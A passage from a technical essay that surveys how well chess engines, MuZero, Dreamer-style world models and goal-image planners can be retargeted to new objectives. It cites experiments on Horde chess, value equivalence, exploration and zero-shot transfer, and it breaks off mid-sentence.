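A fairer comparison sets the network beside the level 0 engine, with both playing the same four stronger engines.

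| Wins in 200 games against levels 1–4 | As White (old aim, new pieces) | As Black (new aim, familiar pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 | 24 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 0 | 11 | 54 |

The network won more games than the weakest engine with the old aim, but fewer than half as many with the new one. This suggests that changing the aim hurt the network more than changing the pieces did, although the comparison uses only one engine and fairly few games.

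### How much Horde can tell us

Even as Black, the network faced unfamiliar positions as well as a new aim. The opposing army was all pawns, with no king, so the board looked unlike any in its training data. Some of the losses may come from evaluating such positions badly rather than from pursuing the wrong goal.

Taking an undefended pawn is usually good in standard chess, and in Horde it also brings Black closer to winning. The network would therefore make many useful captures even without adapting to the new aim, so its 45 wins are weak evidence that it adapted. A better test would give both sides ordinary pieces and make captures harmful, for example by awarding the win to the first player to lose all their pieces.

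The network also had no input for specifying the new aim, and the researchers did not train it further on Horde. Their results therefore show how well it could adapt to a new goal without new data or further training. Nobody measured whether it would have caught up with the weakest engine after a few thousand practice games or needed almost as much training as it had for chess.

The ratings are also a poor basis for comparing this network with DeepMind's, which reached 2895 on Lichess. That rating came from blitz games against people, and DeepMind's network reached only 2299 against programs. The new network played mostly against programs and was rated 1550 in bullet, which is faster than blitz, and 1493 in blitz. DeepMind's player also used action-values instead of cloning, and had outside help with finishing won games and avoiding repetition. The new network had no such help and drew 41%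 of its bullet games, often by repetition. It does seem to be a weaker player, since it solved 58.8% of familiar puzzles and DeepMind's solved 95.4% of a similar set. But the 2895 and 1550 ratings both come from standard chess, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of changing the aim.

### Why ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde

Even with run-time search, Stockfish needed changes to its code before it could play Horde and several other variants. Lichess' *Stockfish is learning* (2016) explains that the unmodified program plays only standard chess and Chess960, and that volunteers made the changes. It attributes the problem to Stockfish's goal-driven design, since Black in Horde isn't trying to give checkmate. A simpler obstacle is that the program expects each side to have a king.

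The transformer could play Horde without modification, though badly, whereas Stockfish could not play it until programmers added the new rules. Even at its lowest setting, the resulting variant engine beat the transformer by 68 games to 32.

### Taking Stockfish apart

One thought experiment from online discussions of AI alignment is to retarget Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this aim is trivial. Each player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any under the standard rules, so every move is equally good. It becomes a real problem if each player instead wants the largest possible pawn lead after move 40, or at the end of the game if that comes sooner.

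Some of Stockfish's parts would carry over to this game, and others exist only to win at chess.

| Part | What it does | With the new aim |
|---|---|---|
| Move generator | lists the legal moves and updates the board | works unchanged |
| Tree search | compares lines of play by the scores at their ends | works with the new scores |
| Memory of searched positions | saves repeated work | needs emptying, and must now record the move number |
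| Move-ordering statistics | put moves first that have done well elsewhere in the tree | refill during the new search |
| Evaluation network | estimates the prospects of winning | needs replacing |
| Pruning rules | skip moves that look unpromising | need checking and retuning |
| Endgame tables | give exact results for positions with up to seven pieces | need recomputing |

The tree search carries over because it only compares numbers. *Alpha–beta pruning*, a method that saves the search work, carries over for the same reason. In the earlier minimax example, move B was worth 0 and move A allowed a reply worth −5. A program that has already examined B can abandon A as soon as it finds that reply, since A's other replies cannot make it better than B. This also works with pawn counts, as long as the opponent wants the opposite result. Minimax would predict the wrong replies from an opponent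 who still plays for checkmate.

Replacing the evaluation network is harder than writing a rule to score the new game. Counting pawns takes one line of code and gives the exact score at move 40. But a count at move 10 gives very little indication of which pawns will survive, and the search can't look 30 moves ahead to find out. Stockfish's network solves the same problem in ordinary chess because it has learned which features of a position tend to lead to a win. A network for the pawn game would have to learn which features tend to save pawns, and that requires new training data.

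The pruning rules cause a subtler problem, because the program would still run with the old ones. One rule skips moves that lose material according to fixed piece values, under which a queen is worth about nine pawns. In the new game it can be right to give up the queen to save a pawn, but the old rule might discard that move without examining it. Another rule gives the opponent two moves in a row and abandons the line if the position is still good enough, on the assumption that having the move is an advantage. That assumption often fails for a player who only wants to keep pawns and would rather pass. As in the corridor example, values from the old objective can stop a search from examining the right options.

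The endgame tables would be useless. They record which side wins and how many moves remain until a capture or a pawn move, and none of this gives the best pawn count. Somebody would have to build new ones, using the same method of working backwards from finished games.

### How much the specialised parts are worth

The person who proposed the thought experiment used it against the idea of redirecting a search found inside a trained network. They argued that the best optimiser for a given amount of compute gets much of its speed from shortcuts that work for one objective, and that these shortcuts multiply the speed of a search instead of adding a little to it. If so, a system that could pursue any goal would be far behind a specialised one.

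Move ordering shows how large such a multiplier can be. If every position has b legal moves, a full search to a depth of d moves, counting both sides, examines b^d final positions. Alpha–beta pruning with the best move always first examines only

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With 35 moves per position and a depth of 8, this is about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion, a saving by a factor of 750,000. Without the saving, 3 million positions would be enough for a depth of only about 4. Perfect ordering therefore doubles the depth.

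But these are the two extremes, and a retargeted Stockfish would fall somewhere between them. It orders moves partly by statistics that it gathers during the search, which would soon reflect the new aim. How much its other specialised parts would weaken its play is an empirical question, and chess variants provide some evidence.

The type of evaluation network that Stockfish uses came from shogi. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018, and programmers used it for shogi, with a search based on Stockfish's, before anyone added it to Stockfish. So the search could move to a different game, but it needed an evaluation trained for that game.

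Fairy-Stockfish goes further by letting users define a new variant in a configuration file, which the engine can then play without a network trained for that variant. This generality moderately reduces its playing strength. According to *Playing strength*, a page from the project's wiki, the engine is about 109 Elo weaker at standard chess than a version of Stockfish with a fixed set of variants programmed into it, when both use handwritten evaluations. At that difference, it would score about 35% of the points. At Horde the difference is about 133 Elo, but in a few variants Fairy-Stockfish is stronger.

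These figures are evidence against the claim that general search cannot compete. Specialised knowledge is still needed, though, because according to the wiki, networks trained for particular variants are usually much stronger than the handwritten evaluation. The Fairy-Stockfish project trains these networks with a generalised version of Stockfish's training code, so the training procedure can be reused across variants even though the finished networks cannot.

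Old evaluations can also be harmful in a new game. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan gave simple chess players different combinations of strategic preferences, held tournaments in seven variants, and measured how much each preference contributed to winning. Six of the eleven preferences helped in one game and hurt in another. The variants altered the rules in various ways, so this result covers more than changes of aim.

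### Retraining AlphaZero for new rules

AlphaZero has fewer handwritten parts than Stockfish, and most of its knowledge of chess is in its network. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and used AlphaZero to explore nine changes to the rules of chess. Eight of them change which moves are legal, such as forbidding castling or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth counts stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, instead of a draw. This is retargeting in the strict sense, because the legal moves stay the same and only the score of one kind of ending changes.

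Counting stalemate as a win changed play only modestly. White scored 53.0% in fast games, compared with 51.8% in standard chess, and some endgames that had been draws became wins. Stalemate ended 37.2% of the games that had a winner, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that this figure is inflated because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have given checkmate. A network trained on standard chess would probably still judge most middlegames well under this rule and go wrong mainly in endings, so this is a much milder test than Horde.

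The team did not try such a network. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for every variant, including this one, using the same settings each time. Each run took a million training steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 4.1 billion training examples, and the program ran 800 search simulations for every move of the games that supplied the positions. The same training method worked for all nine variants without redesign. But because no run started from the old network, the experiment does not measure how much doing so could have shortened training, even when only the value of a stalemate changed.

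## Why can a planner with a learned model still be tied to its training reward?

AlphaZero could take up a new chess variant because programmers wrote the variant's rules into its simulator. Outside games, people can rarely write down the dynamics, so a planner has to learn them. The dynamics stay the same when the objective changes, but how easily the planner can be retargeted depends on what its model learned to predict. DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known planner of this type, learns a model that only has to predict what matters for its training reward.

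### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions, all neural networks that train together. The *representation function* h turns past observations, such as the screen images of a video game, into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and outputs action probabilities **p** and a value v, much as AlphaZero's network does for a chess position. In symbols, with superscripts counting imagined steps,

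$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which every position is a hidden state. The program calls g and f once for each hidden state it adds to the tree. For a path of l steps, the result it records for the first action is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

This is the plan-until-habit formula again, with l simulated rewards followed by a stored value. To decide which action to follow at each point, the program picks the one with the highest

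$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the action's average result so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is its probability according to f, known as the *policy prior*. N(s) counts the visits to the hidden state, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly.

In training, the program takes a stretch of recorded experience, runs the model forward over the five actions that the agent really took, and adjusts the weights of all three functions to reduce

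$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three penalties compare the predicted reward with the observed reward u, the predicted value with the later return z, and the predicted probabilities with the search's distribution **π**. None of them compares the hidden state with the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transitions between hidden states have no training target of their own.

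This worked very well for the original objectives. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Where the old reward enters

A developer who wants a trained MuZero to pursue a new objective in a game it has mastered could replace the reward that g predicts, but the new reward would have to be computed from hidden states, which are lists of numbers with no documented meaning. A rule such as "1 if the ball is on the left" is easy to state for a screen image, but to apply it in the search tree, the developer must first find out how to read the ball's position from the hidden state.

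The leaf values also estimate the old reward. As in the corridor example, they mislead any search that stops before it reaches the new reward.

The policy prior learned to imitate searches that pursued the old reward, and it can stop the search from trying other actions. Suppose the prior gives one action a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the favoured action's average value stays at 0.5. An untried action counts as 0, so by the formula above the search would not try the second action until it had made more than 1,500 visits. MuZero ran only 800 rounds of search per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Even if the favoured action scored 0 every time, the search would need about 100 visits before it tried the other.

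A developer could retrain or replace all of these parts. The hidden state is harder to fix because it is trained only to support predictions of reward, value and policy. If it omits information that the new objective depends on, no new reward function, value function or prior that works from the hidden state can recover that information.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea of a good-enough model precise. A model m consists of a reward function r and transition probabilities p. For a policy π, it defines a *Bellman operator*, which takes any function v that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead:

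$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s),\; s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

Applying the operator repeatedly gives the value function of π, so planners that work with values use updates of this kind. Two models m and m̃ are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}$$

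A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true model remains.

When these sets are small, much of the model can stay undetermined. If moves in the five-cell corridor could have random results, describing them fully would take 40 independent numbers, four for each of two moves from each of five cells. A bound proved by Grimm and colleagues allows up to 20 of those numbers to stay undetermined even when the model gives correct updates for both moves and three independent functions.

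Suppose the reward changes, and somebody replaces the correct old rewards in m̃ with the correct new ones. This changes only the first term of the update, so m̃ still agrees with the true model on every function in 𝒱. But planning for the new reward produces new value functions. The agreement extends to these if they are linear combinations of functions in 𝒱, but otherwise it is not guaranteed.

Researchers accept such models because a network has limited capacity. In small test problems, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same capacity trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible.

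Grimm, Barreto and colleagues relaxed the requirement further in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), requiring only that a model give each policy its correct value. If it does this for every deterministic policy, the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real environment, however much the model leaves out. In a grid of four connected rooms, one such model allowed diagonal moves that the real environment forbids, but its errors cancelled out and every policy still had the right value. The guarantee holds for the reward that defined the values. Under a different reward, the errors need not cancel.

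MuZero doesn't fully meet even this condition. In a simplified analysis, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's training loss pushes the model towards correct values only for the policy the agent currently follows.

### Two cups that look the same to the planner

A model can be perfect for one reward and useless for another. For example, a robot receives a cup that is red or blue with equal probability. It can put the cup in the left bin, put it in the right bin, or wait. The old reward is 1 for putting any cup in either bin. With γ = 0.9, putting the cup in either bin has value 1 and waiting has value 0.9, whatever the colour.

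Colour does not affect reward, value or the best policy, so the representation function can map both situations to one hidden state, "cup". The merged model produces the same Bellman updates as the true one for every policy that treats the colours alike and every function that gives them the same value.

The new reward is 1 for a red cup in the left bin or a blue cup in the right bin, and 0 otherwise. A planner with the full model earns 1 every time. A planner that sees only "cup" has to act the same way for both colours. If it chooses left with probability p and right otherwise, its expected reward is

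$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

for every p, and waiting only delays the choice. Searching deeper doesn't help, and neither does giving the planner the correct new reward function, because that function depends on colour and the hidden state doesn't contain it. The developer would have to retrain the representation on data in which colour matters.

The merged model would still work for some other new rewards. For example, it contains everything needed to plan if the robot should now use only the left bin. The training loss also allows the merger but doesn't require it, so a real network may keep the colour. Experiments are needed to find out how much MuZero discards in practice.

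### What MuZero's model gets wrong

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of behaviour unlike the agent's own. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, saving the weights at intervals. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the game actually gave.

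For the agent's own behaviour, predictions over a few steps were almost exact, but the error grew with the number of steps, even within the range used in training (ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). The team also checked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The model predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

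Models saved early in training also poorly predicted how much reward the same agent's later policies would earn, with large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. If a model's estimates don't distinguish better policies from worse ones, they do little to help a search find the better ones.

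The team then tested planning. They replaced the learned leaf values with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the model. They ran the search with the policy prior and also with equal probabilities for all actions, which they call "free search".

| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree, but far worse than with the true dynamics | better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
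| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the policy alone |

Besides saving time, the prior led the search in Cart Pole to action sequences whose rewards the model predicted more accurately than those of sequences examined without it. The prior favours actions the agent often takes, and the model has the most data about those. MuZero also relies on this in board games. It rules out illegal moves only in the current position, and deeper in the tree it depends on the network having learned to avoid moves that never occur in its games.

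Some of the failure of free search may instead come from predicting too far ahead. In Lunar Lander, random play could continue for up to 128 steps, though the model was run forward only ten steps during training. But the guided search used the same kind of random play and did better, so long predictions cannot be the whole explanation.

These results suggest a dilemma for retargeting. A new objective often calls for actions that the old policy avoided. If the developer keeps the prior, the search rarely tries those actions. If the developer removes it, the search relies on the model's inaccurate predictions.

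But the evidence is indirect, because He and colleagues changed the policy and never the reward. They measured errors only in predicting the original reward. Retargeting could be easier than their results suggest when familiar behaviour also serves the new goal. It could also be harder, since the merged model of the cups would pass their tests perfectly and still fail once the goal depended on colour. They also caution against applying their conclusions to agents with additional training losses.

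The problem seems smaller in board games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator even when both searched for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards stayed close to the real game even when the model predicted many moves ahead. In three Atari games, the decoded images stayed close for only about five steps, the number used in training. In both types of game, the errors were generally larger in unfamiliar situations.

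Guei and colleagues connect the difference to the visual complexity of Atari screens. Another possible reason is that nearly every stone on a Go board can affect who wins, so a model trained to predict the winner has to retain information about most of the board.

### Giving the model more to predict

An apparent remedy is to train the model on *auxiliary losses*, which are penalties for failing to predict things other than reward, value and policy. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added three kinds to MuZero. A *reconstruction* loss trains the model to reproduce the screen image, a *contrastive* loss to tell whether one moment follows another, and a *self-predictive* loss to predict its own later hidden states.

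They tested the agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The scores below, out of 1, are from levels the agents had not seen, after training on 500 levels per game. Q-learning learns action values directly from rewards, and the team built this version on the same network as MuZero.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
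| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with the self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

To see what the extra training had recovered, the team decoded images from an ordinary MuZero's hidden states, using a decoder whose training didn't affect those states. In the maze game Chaser, the hidden states gave the character's precise current position but not its position five steps ahead. With reconstruction, the model could track the character's position at future steps. That position matters for the old reward, so ordinary MuZero had lost some relevant details. Rewards alone may be too weak a signal to teach a model everything those rewards depend on.

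Procgen varies the levels but keeps the aim of each game much the same, so Anand and colleagues tested new reward functions in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks but only 26.5% of the time on new ones, with no further training. Reconstruction didn't help, and the success rate on new tasks was 25.0% with it. When MuZero was trained on 45 tasks, its success rate on new ones was 17.7%, or 18.5% with reconstruction. The team suggests that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, but lists other possible causes, including training data that covered too little outside the original tasks.

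Nobody gave the agent the new reward function, so it had to plan with its existing reward predictions, values and prior. Low scores were therefore likely whatever the model contained. The new tasks also involved unfamiliar objects as well as a new objective.

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) came closer to a direct test in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. They trained MuZero with the self-predictive loss and a reward for curiosity, then switched to a task reward and continued training. In the survival game Crafter, this agent scored 16.4 after a million steps on the task reward, compared with 4.4 for an agent that started from scratch.

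The team also reset parts of the agent before the switch to see which were worth keeping. Keeping the dynamics model and the policy prior helped most. Keeping the outputs that predict reward and value for the current state made no visible difference, as one would expect if they were specific to the old reward. The prior's usefulness is consistent with the dilemma above, because this prior came from exploring widely and not from pursuing one narrow goal. The agent still needed new experience and new weights, so its planner did not simply accept a new objective at run time. In RoboDesk, a simulated robot desk where only the reward changed, the pre-trained agent learned faster than one trained from scratch but did not finish with a higher success rate.

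## How well does swapping the reward work when the model was not built around it?

MuZero is hard to give a new goal largely because rewards, values and a policy shaped everything its model learned. A world model can also learn mainly from observations and actions, with the reward kept in a separate part that a developer can replace. Researchers who give such models new rewards often report "zero-shot" results, but they use "zero-shot" for two different procedures.

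### Planning with the new reward or practising in imagination

In *run-time planning*, the agent searches its model with the new reward each time it acts, so it can switch to another reward at its next move. *Imagination training* instead trains a new policy on imagined experience, and the developer has to repeat this training for every new reward.

Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, trains in imagination. Its world model turns each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers like MuZero's hidden state, and predicts how actions change it. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer also trains its model to reconstruct the observation, which encourages the latent state to keep details that don't affect the reward. Two further networks, an *actor* (the policy) and a *critic* (the value function), learn from imagined sequences of states. The critic's target at each imagined step is

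$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where r is the predicted reward, V is the critic's own estimate, and λ, typically 0.95, sets how far the target relies on later imagined steps. As in the plan-until-habit formula, V stands in for everything after the last imagined step, but Dreamer uses the result to train the networks and not to choose a move. When Dreamer acts, it encodes the latest observation and runs the actor once. It is therefore model-based in learning but amortised in acting.

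A developer who gives Dreamer a new reward can train a new critic along with the new actor. No values from the old reward then remain, which avoids the problem that made the one-step agent fail in the corridor.

The standard recipe for doing this comes from Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task. It trains K small networks to predict the features of the next image, and rewards itself for reaching situations where their predictions μ₁ to μ_K disagree:

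$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here μ̄ is the average prediction. Disagreement works better than simple prediction error when the environment is partly random. If a coin flip decides whether the next value is 0 or 1, the prediction error never disappears, but with enough data all the networks predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero and the agent has no reason to keep watching the coin.

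After exploration, the developer supplies a reward function. The program applies it to the stored experience, trains a predictor to estimate the same rewards from latent states, and trains a new actor and critic in imagination. The developer doesn't need to know what the numbers in the latent state mean, because the predictor learns from examples how they relate to reward. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks with simulated bodies, using only camera images. Plan2Explore beat earlier methods of exploring without a task and came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout.

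### What exploration without a task can cover

The quality of a reward-free model is limited by the experience it was trained on. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 ways of rewarding exploration. Nine were forms of curiosity, which reward surprise, uncertainty or learning progress. Four rewarded visits to rarely seen states, and eleven rewarded the agent for producing outcomes that it could reliably tell apart. All used the same Dreamer framework, with three ways of training the latent state.

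The researchers recorded the environment's task rewards while each agent explored, and used them to train a separate reward predictor. They blocked this training from changing the world model or the exploration policy, so the task had no influence on what the agent did. "Zero-shot" here means that the agent had no practice directed at the task, but its reward predictor still learned from those recorded rewards rather than from a newly written description of the reward.

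One experiment used a simulated two-legged walker with three tasks, Stand, Walk and Run, that share the same body and physics. Each agent explored the Stand environment for a million steps. The team then trained a separate actor and critic for each task on experience simulated by the learned model, and compared them with others trained on the experience of an agent that had been rewarded for standing. Curiosity produced the most reusable experience, and with the best models the walker performed each task about as well as an agent trained directly on it. This held whether the agent received body measurements or only camera images. The methods that rewarded distinguishable outcomes did much worse from images.

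On 25 control tasks where the input was body measurements, many of the 24 methods matched the agent trained on the task. In Craftax, a faster version of the survival game Crafter, the best method reached only 51% of that agent's score, even after five million steps of exploration. The walker results held up with images, so images alone can't explain the gap. Keller and colleagues attribute it to the game's structure, in which a player must gather and combine resources over long sequences before the next achievement becomes possible.

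Gaps in what the agent explored could produce the same pattern. An agent that never makes a stone pickaxe while exploring gives the world model no example of making one and the reward predictor no example of the reward for it. The team's tests with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen are consistent with this. The arm and kitchen were the same in every task, but results varied widely. One curiosity method succeeded every time at the microwave task, while none of the 24 methods managed the hinged cabinet and only one had any success with the bottom burner (20%).

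Some practice on the task helped a great deal in Craftax. The best method scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of it, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. But this leaves out the five million steps of exploration, so for a single task, starting from scratch would have taken less experience in total. If n tasks shared one explored model and each showed the same saving, exploration would pay for itself once

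$$5 + 0.5\,n < 3.1\,n$$

which means from the second task onwards. The calculation is rough because the team measured the two learning curves in slightly different ways, and it counts only interaction with the game, not computation.

### Naming what the reward depends on

Plan2Explore still has to learn a reward predictor for each new task. In *neurosymbolic world models*, the developer can replace the reward function directly. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, add a layer of named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, to Dreamer's model. A network estimates these properties from the latent state (z, h), and the reward depends on nothing else:

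$$p(r \mid z,h) = \sum_{s} p(r \mid s)\; p(s \mid z,h)$$

Here s stands for the named properties, the model has learned p(s | z, h), and the developer writes the rule p(r | s). Changing the objective means replacing only p(r | s). For continuous properties, an integral replaces the sum.

In a grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal (x_g, y_g), and the model estimates the two coordinates independently, the formula becomes

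$$p(r=1 \mid z,h) = \Pr(x=x_g \mid z,h)\cdot\Pr(y=y_g \mid z,h)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the goal's column and 0.8 to its row, the predicted reward is 0.72. When the goal moves, the same two distributions give the probabilities for the new column and row. The named properties don't have to describe the whole situation. The direction the agent faces affects its next move but not its reward, so it can stay in the latent state.

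Tamassia and colleagues tested both zero-shot procedures in two grid worlds, two three-dimensional worlds of connected rooms, and Sokoban. They trained each model with one fixed goal, then moved the goal to the opposite side of the map or, in Sokoban, moved the target squares for the crates. They planned at run time with Monte Carlo tree search, using 256 expansions per move, no learned values at the leaves and no further training. The table gives success rates, with nine episodes per cell, for models that received the true coordinates throughout training. In harder versions, the agent starts further from the goal or must move more crates.

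| Environment | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Large grid | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Small 3D rooms | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| Large 3D rooms | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The search succeeded 75.6% of the time overall, and 69.6% of the time with models that had received the true properties only at a few important places. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded 79.3% of the time, so most of the failures come from the search rather than from errors in the model. The reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so until the tree reaches the goal, nothing distinguishes a good direction from a bad one. In the large 3D rooms, each action moves or turns the agent half as far as in the small ones, so reaching the goal takes about twice as many actions.

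Imagination training worked better over long distances. With full coordinate labels, new actors learned the moved goal almost immediately in all five environments. With partial labels, they struggled only in the large 3D rooms. The comparison isn't exact, because these actors started from random positions, some presumably close to the goal. But the improvement probably comes from the new critic, which carries information about the goal back through the imagined states and so guides the actor even when it is far away. However, this method requires more training for every new goal.

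Ordinary Dreamer agents failed almost everywhere when retrained on stored experience with the new rewards filled in. Two facts weaken this as evidence against the Plan2Explore recipe. Dreamer had never reliably learned the original task in the large grid or Sokoban. Its experience also came mainly from pursuing a single goal, with a separate exploration phase in only three of the five environments.

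The method depends on each named property representing what its name describes. If the training goal is in the top-right room, a network that receives no coordinate labels can give every cell except the goal the same coordinates and still predict the training reward perfectly. If those coordinates happened to be the new goal's, the new reward function would give a reward almost everywhere. Partial labels carry a similar risk, since the network may assign one of the few labelled positions to unlabelled cells. To counter this, Tamassia and colleagues penalise overconfident predictions.

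A new objective may also depend on a property the developer never named. If the developer had named "bin" but not "colour", they could send the robot that sorts red and blue cups to a different bin, but they could not use the named properties to write a rule about colour. The latent state may well contain the colour, because the model learns to reconstruct images, but the developer would have no direct way to use it.

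### Giving the goal as a picture

A picture can specify a goal without any named properties. In DINO-WM, the planner receives a photograph of the desired result, and Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, score a plan by how close its predicted outcome comes to that photograph:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

The vector z_g contains the features of the goal image, and ẑ_T contains the features that the model predicts after T actions. The features come from DINOv2, an image network trained on general pictures, which the researchers keep fixed. They train only the part that predicts how actions change the features, using recordings collected in advance, without rewards. The features therefore don't depend on any of the planner's tasks and would very probably preserve the colour of a cup.

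The program searches for a good plan with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws many action sequences at random, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the best-scoring ones, and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, the agent carries out the start of the best plan and plans again.

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM in six simulated environments, including mazes, pushing an object across a table, and gathering loose particles into a square. They report that on the hardest tasks it reached goals 45% more successfully, on average, than earlier methods. But the goals were often close. In the pushing task, the team chose only goals the agent could reach within 25 steps.

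Similar planning works on physical robots. Meta's model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). It is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a model that predicts features of missing or future parts of a video instead of the pixels. The developers then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings without task labels, so it could also predict the effects of actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the resulting planner could grasp and move objects in places it had never encountered, without rewards or training for the particular task. But people supplied *subgoals*, which mark intermediate stages of a longer job, so the planner only had to work out how to get from one stage to the next.

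A picture is also a limited way to state an objective. It can show a cup in the left bin, but not "red cups go left and blue cups go right", which takes several pictures and a rule for choosing among them. The distance C also counts everything in the image, including the position of the robot's arm, whether or not the user cares about it.

### Learning a score from examples

Some planners take their objective from a *reward head*, a small network that estimates the score from the model's features. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used one with a JEPA model in four simulated tasks. They fitted the head to recorded observations with known scores, then planned with the cross-entropy method. A developer could presumably fit a different head to a new objective without changing the world model, although the team kept each task's objective the same.

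This kind of planning requires far more computation per decision than an actor does. The planner tries 256 sequences in each of 6 rounds and predicts 5 stages ahead, where a stage is a block of five actions. It makes

$$256 \times 6 \times 5 = 7{,}680$$

predictions before it carries out a single block. An episode of 50 actions takes 76,800 predictions. Many of them can run at the same time, but each decision still involves 30 stages of prediction in a row. Dreamer's actor would need one pass per action.

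The planner looks only 25 actions ahead, so its success also depends on how the score measures progress. In one task, an agent must leave a room through a doorway to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. Zhang and colleagues based the score on the length of the route through the doorway, not the straight-line distance. The score therefore improved as the agent approached the doorway, and the planner succeeded every time. A well-designed score like this provides much of the guidance that a value function would, but someone has to redesign it for each new goal. The planners with neurosymbolic models received a reward only at the goal, so they had no such guidance.

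In normal conditions, the planner also succeeded every time in two of the other three tasks. It never fully succeeded in PushT, which involves pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The reward head looked accurate on average, but nearly all of its validation examples were failures. Of 90,300 images, 86,466 scored below 0.1 and only 114 scored 0.5 or more. For scores above 0.7, the head's estimates were consistently too low, with a typical error of about 0.26, so it was least reliable in the states the planner most needed to recognise. A head trained on more balanced data raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.31 but still produced no complete successes, so the reward head can't have been the only problem.

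Learned rewards also transfer poorly between kinds of task. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained language models to judge how much progress an agent had made in five text-based environments, which included household chores, online shopping and stacking blocks. They measured error by

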